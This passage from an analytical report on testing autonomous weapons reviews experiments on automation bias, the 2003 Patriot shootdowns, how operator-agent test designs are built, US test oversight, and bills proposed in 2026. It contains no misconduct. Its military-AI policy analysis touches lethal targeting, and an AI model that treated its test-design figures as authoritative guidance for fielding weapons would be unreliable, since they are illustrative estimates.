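A confirmed bad cause can justify refusing or restricting a weapon, but a clean result should not replace any test flights. How much explanation officials demand could depend on the weapon, as the directive's reference to consequences allows. A ship's gun that fires only at fast incoming missiles over open sea has few civilian objects to confuse with its targets, so trials can supply most of the evidence. A munition that searches for targets in a valley full of buses needs an explanation that has survived attempts to refute it. If its developer can't provide one, officials could still approve it, but only for the kinds of ground, vehicles and weather included in its flight tests.

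## Do explanations help people judge when to trust an agent?

Even an accurate explanation can mislead the officer who reads it. In several experiments, people who saw an AI's reasons became more likely to accept its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Explanations helped when they let people spot mistakes faster. A missile crew with a minute to decide may have no time to check anything, so explanations are probably more useful before and after an engagement than during one.

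### Advice with and without reasons

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether product reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. They had help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their answers, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, including when it was wrong.

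The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its estimates. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but people who saw the formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. An explanation could therefore pass a test of whether it helps people predict an agent's behaviour without helping them notice when the agent is wrong.

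Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford found that explanations can reduce people's reliance on wrong advice. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations helped when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. When checking was still laborious, people tended not to do it.

Some designs make people think before they accept advice. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard had some participants decide before they saw the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants relied less on wrong advice than those who were only shown an explanation with the answer. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a developer who chose an interface by user ratings could pick one that does less to prevent it.

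None of the participants in these experiments were choosing what to attack. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that about a third of the studies it covered used simulated AI, and it calls for more work with people who do the job in question. The experiments are good evidence that explanations can backfire, but they can't show how often this would happen in a command post.

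### Cadets with ten seconds to decide

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested reliance on AI in a military task, though the advice came without explanations. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

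In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These mistakes occurred in 3.9 percent of all the easier rounds with AI advice for cadets and 9.0 percent for civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent.

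The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, although the groups had similar overall trust in AI, averaging 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1. Their answers to some individual questions did differ. On balance, civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than humans while cadets slightly disagreed, and cadets worried more about AI's dangers.

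Cadets switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when they described it as still in testing. The description had no bearing on whether the advice was right in this experiment, though in real life it would be sensible to trust a tested adviser more. Soldiers may therefore follow an agent more readily because officials have approved it, which would make a mistaken approval more dangerous.

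Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which is probably too high. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds, and about four in nine of these came with AI advice, or roughly 1,560 in all. The published result covers a similar number, 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone whose first answer was right and who kept it would then count as having rejected good advice.

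Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used the same task with 9,000 adults. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a one-day AI course could make some of them rely on an agent too much.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

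Patriot is a US Army air defence system that can identify and fire at incoming missiles automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Its software followed programmed rules rather than learned ones, but its crews still had to judge when to trust it, as an officer supervising a learned agent would.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Patriot crew's screen showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired.

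The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew had poor information about what else was in the sky.

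The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had not focused on training them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

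Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who assessed the shootdowns, describes how this failed on 2 April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

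US Central Command said in its summary that a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024) reports that a second battery reached the same conclusion, and that the combined reports strengthened the operators' belief that the threat was real. If interference misled both batteries, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Accounts also differ on the soldiers' conduct. Investigators found violations of launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, while Hawley believes that the crews acted as the Army had trained them.

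The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the war and only nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles. Patriot's two mistakes amounted to about 1 in 20,000 flights, a rate that would look excellent in a test report, but they were also 2 of its 11 engagements. The board said the automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

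After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its permission. The Army later added more checks on decisions to fire, trained crews on similar incidents and taught them to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Britain's recommendations included a cockpit warning for every type of identification failure.

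### What an explanation would have told the crew

If the Patriot had displayed an accurate explanation of how it classified the Tornado, the crew would have read that the object was descending towards the battery like an anti-radiation missile and had not answered the query. Both facts would have given them more reason to fire. They needed to know what the classification had not taken into account, such as the missing codes and the friendly aircraft due to land nearby.

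The same explanation could have been very useful a year earlier. A reviewer who read the criteria could have asked how often a friendly aircraft with faulty identification equipment would meet them, and testers could have flown such an aircraft towards a battery to find out.

Teaching people to doubt the machine can also lead to mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The paper contrasts the Navy, which trained Aegis crews to rely on human judgment, with the Army, which preferred to let Patriot run automatically. Both approaches led to disasters under stress.

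The cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in December 2024, firing at two friendly F/A-18s within about a minute and hitting one. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming missile. In its published findings, the Navy blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The ship had rejoined the group only three days earlier, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The published findings don't mention automation bias, but the case shows that a crew's performance can depend on people outside its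 control room.

### Testing the operator and the agent together

Brookings points out that testing each member of a human-machine team separately does not show how the team will perform. A joint test has to measure how often people accept the agent's right outputs and how often they reject its wrong ones. If the agent is right with probability *a*, and people accept right outputs with probability *r* and reject wrong ones with probability *w*, the share of correct decisions is:

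*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

This total can hide what matters most. Suppose a targeting agent marks 1,000 vehicles, 900 of them correctly, and testers compare officers who see its explanations with officers who don't. These are hypothetical results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right marks accepted (of 900) | 765 | 855 |
| Wrong marks rejected (of 100) | 60 | 40 |
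| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 825 | 895 |
| Wrong vehicles attacked | 40 | 60 |

Explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 82.5 to 89.5 percent, but officers also attack 50 percent more wrong vehicles. An officer who approved everything without looking would make even more correct decisions, 900 out of 1,000 (90 percent), but would attack all 100 wrong vehicles. Testers should therefore report separately how often officers approve attacks on right and wrong vehicles, and set a pass mark for each.

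They should also record what people would have decided without the agent. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, measures how often people end up right after initially disagreeing with the AI. This measure leaves out people who already agreed with the AI, so it avoids the problem in the West Point figures.

Real errors may be too rare to test with. If the agent gets one mark in 100 wrong, officers who check 1,000 marks will have only about ten errors to catch, so testers have to plant more. But if they plant so many that every third mark is wrong, officers will soon become suspicious. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

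A realistic test would therefore include long periods in which the agent works well. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An hour of constant alarms on a simulator would test crews only under the conditions of that last minute.

A good test therefore needs many crews. If one group rejects 60 percent of wrong marks and the other rejects 40 percent, testers need about 97 wrong marks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each crew sees only one wrong mark, that takes 194 crews. Showing each crew three over several days would reduce the number to about 65, or somewhat more because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar.

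Tests should also include cases where the agent wrongly gives no warning. An operator may then fail to act, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call an error of omission. The West Point experiment couldn't measure this, since every piece of advice named an aircraft as friendly or hostile. A test for a munition's operator could include an ambulance that the agent labels as a troop carrier and an armoured vehicle that it fails to detect. Testers should use the real time limit, displays and radio links. They should sometimes cut the links, because those who fired on the Tornado had a poor connection to their headquarters.

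Asking operators whether they trust the agent can't replace these measures. Even operators' behaviour can mislead testers who don't know when the agent was wrong, and the studies of pilots' trust linked to the X-62A programme lacked that information.

### Where explanations earn their place

Supporters of explanations have a good case outside the engagement itself. Brookings argues that without explanations, engineers may be unable to stop an agent from repeating a mistake, and operators who don't understand the agent may delay and lose the speed it was meant to provide. After an accident, an explanation confirmed by experiment could show whether to retrain the agent, restrict where units use it or change the display.

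Explanations can also help while the design can still be changed. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that letting operators comment only at the final tests often leads to a confusing interface and a higher risk of accidents. An operator who saw early why a munition marked certain buses might ask for a display that shows the ground beneath each vehicle. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise treats opacity as a problem with the design rather than with the operator.

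Instructors could turn an explanation into a short rule for trainees. If testers have confirmed that a recogniser relies on the ground around a vehicle to identify it, trainees can practise with examples of buses on dirt roads until they learn to distrust the targets it marks there. They then need no explanation during an attack. The case for this kind of training rests more on argument and past accidents than on controlled experiments, so a service should compare crews trained with and without it.

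During an engagement, a display should give the operator information for checking the agent's output, rather than reasons to accept it. It could show when someone last observed the target, which identification checks failed and whether the agent is operating outside the conditions it was tested in. Planning staff with an hour could also write down their own preferred option before looking at the agent's, but a Patriot crew with a minute would not have time and would depend on limits that officials set beforehand.

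## Who should do the checking, and what would stricter rules cost?

The military service that wants a combat agent usually tests it too, and the Pentagon office that checks those tests lost about half its staff in 2025. Several bills in Congress in 2026 would write testing rules into law, but none sets a maximum error rate, and none had become law by 9 December. Stricter rules would make testing slower and more expensive, but a military can recover much of the lost time by paying for more test teams.

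### Who tests now

The company that builds an agent tests it first. Its engineers know the software best, but the company gets paid when the military accepts the product. The service's programme office then oversees developmental testing. Its staff work for the government, but their superiors judge them largely on whether the weapon arrives on time and within budget.

Separate organisations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, carry out operational testing. They report to their service's leaders rather than to the programme office, so they can criticise a weapon without its manager's permission, but they still belong to a service that wants the weapon. For major programmes, US law also bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test unless they would help to run or maintain the weapon in war.

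Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to add a check from outside the armed services. The director needs Senate confirmation, reports to the Secretary of Defense and sends Congress an annual report. The office approves the services' test plans for the programmes it oversees, observes the trials, and reports whether they were adequate and whether the weapon works, but it runs few tests itself. A major programme can't enter full production until Congress has the director's report.

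However, the director can't veto a weapon, and the Secretary can buy one even after a bad report. The production rule applies only to programmes above a certain size, so it may never cover a cheap drone with a learned target recogniser. Unlike airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve, weapons don't need approval from a regulator outside the Pentagon.

### Cuts to the test office

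In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The official reason was that an internal review had found redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that critical programmes could go without adequate oversight.

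The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

The official reason is convincing only if the test office was causing a lot of delay. The Government Accountability Office examined this in 2015. The services reported significant disputes with the test office over testing in 42 of the 454 programmes it had overseen in five years, or about 9 percent. The auditors studied ten of these disputes and found that the test office had valid concerns in all of them. The study is old and did not cover learned agents, but it makes it unlikely that the test office was delaying most programmes.

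The cuts also eliminate few test flights, because the services fly them. The Pentagon loses people who might notice a gap in a service's plan, for example that nobody intends to fly a radar-hunting munition over trucks with radio masts. With half the staff, the office has to oversee fewer programmes or spend less time on each.

### Certification before a contract

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, proposes requiring certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for a system. Officials have the most influence at that point, because a company that is still competing has a strong reason to hand over its weights and training data. Once officials have paid for a production line, they have a reason to accept a mediocre result. The US Air Force, for example, ordered its first uncrewed fighters into production while weapons tests were still going on.

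Officials can only certify something that exists, though. They could test a finished target recogniser before buying it, but if an aircraft is still being designed, they could assess only the company's methods. The rule would also favour large firms, which can afford months of trials before they earn anything. The Pentagon could avoid both problems by paying several companies for prototypes and requiring certification before it awards a production contract.

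Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also urged Congress to give members of the armed forces final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Giving them that authority would not show whether a weapon works, since an officer can have full authority over a munition that misidentifies buses as troop carriers.

### The Coons-Reed bill

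In June 2026, Reed and fellow Democratic senator Chris Coons introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. It copies many of the current directive's tests but changes who signs off on a weapon. Three senior officials must now approve a weapon before development, and three must approve it before fielding. Under the bill, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify the weapon alone before development, and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding.

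Approval by one official is faster and makes clear who is responsible if the weapon fails. But the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose job includes getting new technology into service, and the policy office, which has less stake in any particular technology, would lose its vote.

The bill would give the test office a larger role by requiring its director to "ensure" that each covered system works as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The requirement would apply regardless of a system's size or how the Pentagon buys it, so it would include the cheap drones that now fall outside the production rule. However, the office has half its former staff and would struggle to examine every system.

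The workload depends on how officials read the bill, and lawyers could argue for either a broad or a narrow reading. The review covers every "artificial intelligence capability" as well as every autonomous weapon, and each verification lasts three years. If 600 such capabilities needed verification, the Under Secretary would have to renew about 200 a year, or four a week, and could hardly study them all closely. But the bill exempts systems that are not weapons, which could exclude most of those capabilities, including a planning tool like Agent Network.

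The three-year limit would be new, but engineers who retrain an agent every month would produce 36 versions in that time. The bill requires suitable tests after a change, but it also treats a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified, without saying how similar the variant must be.

The bill also sorts weapons into two levels, according to whether a failure would pose little risk to human life or a moderate to high risk. The review and testing requirements are the same for both levels, so the bill does not require more evidence for more dangerous weapons.

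### The Schiff bill

On 8 June, U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stricter bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. It would keep three signatures at each stage and require the officials to verify jointly. Testers would have to include realistic civilian activity in their trials and check resistance to cyberattack every quarter.

The directive lets a munition that can pick its own targets skip senior review if the service intends to use it only against targets an operator has picked. The Schiff bill's wording would close this gap. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if the weapon cannot operate autonomously, so a service could no longer avoid review by promising to leave the autonomous mode switched off.

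The bill would also narrow the exemption for defensive weapons. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea would remain exempt, but one whose engagement zone includes a densely populated area would need the review to certify that it can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings.

Each system would have to record its target data, its "decision logic" and its operators' actions in enough detail for investigators to check afterwards whether an attack complied with the rules. Target data and operators' actions are fairly easy to record, but a neural network's decision logic is not. A clearer rule would require keeping the sensor images, the outputs and an exact copy of the software, so that investigators could replay the attack.

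The test office would run a central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour. Its value would depend on what units report, and commanders who expect punishment for every entry will report little. The repository would therefore work better if it also accepted near misses and kept them separate from disciplinary cases.

Two provisions would have serious drawbacks. One would bar an uncrewed weapon that has lost its radio link from selecting and attacking targets an operator had not already chosen. An enemy could then jam the link to stop a munition from searching a valley by itself, and the ability to do that is a main reason for making it autonomous. The rule would prevent some mistaken attacks that testers might not predict, but it limits what a weapon may do without improving the evidence about it.

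The other expensive provision concerns weapons already in use. The act would take effect 180 days after it became law, and the Secretary would have another 180 days to review every covered system. The military would have to stop using any system that the Secretary could not attest was compliant. But the bill also calls for regular reports justifying the "continued fielding" of systems that don't comply, so it is unclear how strict the deadline would be. A sensible version would let units keep using an older weapon in limited settings, such as open desert, while it awaited testing.

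Neither bill contains a general waiver like the one the Deputy Secretary can grant today. The Coons-Reed bill does allow a temporary waiver of the updated legal review in a real conflict or for "compelling national interest", and it sets no limit on how long the waiver can last.

### The defence act

According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a draft of the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US defence policy, that includes rules for autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today reports that the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and added substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's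 aim as keeping people in authority over lethal force.

The additions matter for testing and investigation, because the Coons-Reed bill requires neither targeting records nor an incident repository. The committee's draft had both:

| | Coons-Reed bill | Schiff bill | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before fielding | One under secretary, after consulting the Vice Chairman | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman, jointly | The existing review process, written into law |
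| Test evidence | Realistic trials against adaptive adversaries | The same, with realistic civilian activity | Realistic trials against adaptive adversaries |
| Targeting records | Not required | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions | Target-selection data and logic |
| Incident repository | None | Run by the test office | Covers failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and would have applied the rules as the weapons spread.

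The House of Representatives put more emphasis on speed and test facilities. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a summary of the act, promises fewer "needless regulations" and faster development of autonomous systems. A House subcommittee draft proposed regional test hubs and a central repository. Despite the similar name, this repository would list laboratories and ranges that testers could use, according to the House Armed Services Committee, and would not collect reports of weapons that had failed. The House passed its bill on 22 July.

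Senate committee leaders released a negotiated text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The House released its own version the same day, and the title of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that some differences remained. The next day, The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) described the result as a compromise bill. The bill was not yet law, so it did not bind the Pentagon.

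Some testing provisions did reach the December text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the test repository and regional hubs, on deputy directors for the operational test office, and on test corridors for small drones. It also keeps a section on an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes, which was in the Senate committee's draft too.

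It is less clear whether negotiators kept the rules on autonomous weapons, including those on targeting records, the incident repository and the test office's new duties. The rules do not appear in the December bill's sections on procurement or on research and testing. But this doesn't show that negotiators dropped them, because the committee's draft, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), had placed them much later, with other sections on AI.

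The previous year's defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and to set up a steering committee on evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The framework could give testers a common method, but it does not require an outside body to approve a weapon.

### Would the new command test its own weapons?

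On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The command should begin working by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A Pentagon memo dated 30 November gives the command the mission of helping to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", but does not mention testing.

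The command might end up testing weapons anyway. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and officials plan to discuss with Congress by the end of December its powers to buy equipment. If the command gains a service's power to buy drones, it could also become responsible for testing them, as a service is, although no published decision settles this.

A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate committee's draft would have created a similar one, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, whose duties included training, doctrine and operational use of its systems. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act, so the headquarters could start work before any law defines its role in testing.

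It would be safer for the command to supply crews and equipment, and for an operational test agency outside it to choose the conditions, keep the test data secret and judge the results. The command's crews would know how they use the drones and could report a fault the same day. The command might also own the aircraft, ranges and spare parts that testers need. But its commander would want the weapons, buy them and answer for a deadline. The opening date is ten months after the memo, about as long as one team would need to test a single munition in a narrowed operating envelope.

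### What the trials would cost

Most of the cost of stricter testing depends on how many conditions a service wants to approve. Suppose a test flight costs $10,000, including the crew, the range and the repair of reusable aircraft. For a permitted failure rate of 1 percent and no failures in the trials, the costs would be:

| What the trials support | Flights | Time at 20 a day | Time at 100 a day | Cost |
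|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average over all conditions flown | 299 | 15 days | 3 days | $3 million |
| Each of 20 combinations | 5,980 | 10 months | 2 months | $60 million |
| Each of 600 combinations | 179,400 | 25 years | 5 years | $1.8 billion |

The $300 million that Hegseth expected to save each year by shrinking the test office would pay for five sets of trials like the one in the middle row. One set would add 12 percent to the price of 10,000 munitions at $50,000 each. If a service bought only 500, the trials would cost more than twice as much as the munitions. A single rule for every weapon would therefore discourage small purchases, including experiments that might help testers learn what goes wrong.

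More test teams would shorten the trials without weakening the evidence. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) takes roughly this view in *Safe and Effective*, a 2025 report on Pentagon testing. The report treats better testing as part of fielding AI successfully and calls for the Pentagon to strengthen its testing capacity. The regional hubs and drone corridors in the December bill would fit that approach if Congress also paid for staff to run them.

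Extra testing capacity has limits. Five teams can fly five times as many trials a day, but they still have to wait for snow to test in it, and they need independent images of enemy vehicles, which intelligence officers may not have. They also need specialists who understand learned controllers. It makes little sense to build new ranges while cutting the office that checks whether the services use them well.

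### Does hurrying give a military an advantage?

Those who want faster fielding argue that a rival will not wait. The war in Ukraine is strong evidence for this view, since a new weapon there may work at its best for only two weeks. But fielding a weapon early gives no advantage if the weapon does not work.

The two risks can be compared on military grounds alone. Suppose a weapon is useful for *W* days before the enemy adapts, and there is a probability *f* that the untested version has a fault that makes it useless. Fielding it at once gives an average of *W*(1 − *f*) useful days. If testers can find the fault and engineers can fix it in *t* days, testing first gives *W* − *t*. Testing is better when:

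*f* > *t* / *W*

If *W* is 14 days, a three-day test is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is above 21 percent, and a one-day test when it is above 7 percent. For a weapon that stays useful for a year, even a 15-day test is worthwhile when the chance is above 4 percent. The calculation leaves out anyone a faulty weapon would kill, and counting those deaths would strengthen the case for testing. It also assumes that the test finds the fault, which is optimistic if the fault is rare.

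Serious faults in new autonomous systems are common enough to matter. The US Navy tested uncrewed boats off California in the summer of 2025. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and another ran into it, and that in a separate accident a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towing vessel. Nobody died. These accidents don't establish a fault rate for other systems, but a few days of trials can reveal such failures before sailors depend on the boats in combat.

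Faults that aren't caught before deployment can also slow a military down. After the Patriot shootdowns, commanders restricted the batteries and lost some of the quick reaction that automation was meant to provide. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) argues for legal guardrails partly on safety grounds, and people who prioritize speed have reason to want some of the same checks.

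### Would rivals slow down too?

Critics of fast fielding also warn of a race. If one country fields agents with little testing, its rival may fear falling behind and cut its own tests, until both have weapons that neither understands well. This is plausible because each side sees the other's announcements more easily than its test results. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which helped to justify a rapid expansion of the US force. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

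That history is evidence that fear of a rival can make a military hurry, but weaker evidence that careful testing by one side would slow the other. China's rules for testing learned controllers are largely secret, so US officials can't easily tell whether their own restraint has any effect.

But the case for testing does not depend entirely on China's response. If agents rushed into service often fail, the United States gains by testing them whatever China does. Cooperation becomes necessary when rushed weapons work well enough to win battles but still kill many civilians by mistake, because a military then gains from cutting tests while other people suffer much of the harm. Common rules, such as those under discussion in Geneva, would help most then, though governments would still need a way to check that others were following them.

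### Could some autonomous weapons spare lives?

The ethical case for deploying autonomous weapons quickly is that they might make fewer deadly mistakes than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. If such a weapon existed, each month of unnecessary testing would lead to deaths that the weapon could have prevented.

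The argument is strongest for defences against missiles. A gun that destroys an incoming missile may save a ship's whole crew, and a person may be too slow to fire it. Both Senate bills make exceptions for such defences. There is much less evidence for weapons that search for vehicles or people, because militaries have published no trials comparing an autonomous weapon with soldiers doing the same task in realistic conditions.

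The Coons-Reed bill suggests how officials could handle such a claim. It would exempt a weapon that lacks continuous human monitoring if the Secretary, after a review, found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives with constant human supervision. Congress's defence committees would then have 30 days to object.

To use that exemption honestly, the Pentagon would need to test autonomous munitions alongside supervised ones. Suppose supervised munitions attack the wrong vehicle in 2 percent of encounters, and an autonomous one is expected to do so in 1 percent. Testers would need about 2,300 encounters with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would also have to give both munitions the same targets, civilian traffic and jamming, because the autonomous one could look safer only because it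 faced easier conditions.

A weapon with a lower error rate may still lead to more deaths if units use it more often. If commanders launch 100 supervised attacks and 2 percent hit the wrong vehicle, there will be 2 mistakes. If they launch 300 attacks with an autonomous munition because it is more convenient, a 1 percent error rate will produce 3. Officials therefore need to estimate how often units will use the weapon as well as how accurately it attacks.

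The possibility of saving lives is a good reason to run comparative tests early and pay for enough teams to finish them quickly. It does not justify skipping the tests, because without results officials can't tell whether a weapon would spare civilians or attack more of them. Where a defence is urgently needed, officials can field it first against missiles over open water and keep it away from airliners and towns until testers have measured how it behaves near them.
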